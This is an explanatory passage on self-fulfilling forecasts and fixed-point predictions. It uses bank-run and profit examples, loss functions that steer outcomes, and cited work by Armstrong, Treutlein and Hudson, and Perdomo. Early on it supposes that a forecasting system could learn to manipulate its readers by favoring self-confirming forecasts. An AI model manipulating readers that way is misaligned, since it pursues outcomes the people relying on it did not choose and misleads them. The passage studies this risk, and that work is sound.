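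Armstrong grants that most forecasts probably change behavior only a little. Large effects are most plausible when a forecast suggests a new course of action, as both of these forecasts do. But a system that keeps giving whichever ordinary forecasts are most self-confirming might also gradually learn to manipulate its readers.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that a system that reports fixed points without optimizing which one it picks is still safer than one that maximizes its score. The first system doesn't select outcomes for a goal that its users may not share, and people can try to use it only where the sole fixed point is safe. Treutlein and Hudson accept that searching for a fixed point can still have bad consequences, and that the safest system would predict only what it can't influence.

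A variation on the company example shows why it may not be enough for a system to avoid optimizing. Suppose the staff aim for the predicted profit and always fall 1% short. A forecast of $100,000 is wrong by only $1,000, but the only fixed point is zero. A system that repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting profit halves the forecast every 69 revisions. If it works through thousands of revisions before answering, its first answer will be close to zero, even though nothing in the procedure favors a low profit. Allowing an error of $1,000 would permit the forecast of $100,000, but it would also permit every smaller number. Armstrong similarly argues that, in the donor example, loosening the standard of accuracy doesn't bring the forecast back to what would have happened without a forecast.

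### Steering in the open

A payer can state which outcome they want instead of leaving it to chance or to the forecaster. Perdomo describes this approach, which Kim and Perdomo discussed in 2023. The payer builds the goal into the loss function, the rule that assigns a penalty to each prediction and outcome. A loss of (p − y)² rewards accuracy, while a loss of −y rewards the forecaster for making the event happen, whatever the forecast was.

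For the bank, a payer could combine accuracy with a charge w for each run:

(p − y)² + wy.

Without the charge, the newspaper does best by publishing 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. With a charge of 0.03, it does better by publishing 3%, which makes a run 8.2% likely. Its expected loss is then about 0.081, compared with 0.082 for publishing 100%. The charge prevents about 86 runs per 100 banks. A larger charge would work too, so the payer doesn't need to know the response function exactly.

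Open steering lets people see the goal and argue about it, whereas a payer who rewards only accuracy may cause a run without meaning to. But the resulting forecast is incorrect. The newspaper publishes 3% when the chance of a run is 8.2%, and with a very large charge it would publish about 1% when the chance is 8.1%. If the payer also required a fixed point, the newspaper would publish 10%, and there would be about two more runs per 100 banks.

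*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) summarizes Khosrowi's objections to both welcoming and resisting a prediction's influence on the outcome. Those who welcome it may let their values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility, while those who try to counteract it may give up its benefits. Credibility matters less when nobody reads the number as a probability. A hospital could use a model only to decide which discharged patients get a follow-up visit, and accept inaccurate numbers if fewer patients had to return. But depositors who read a 3% forecast in a newspaper will take it as the chance of a bank run.
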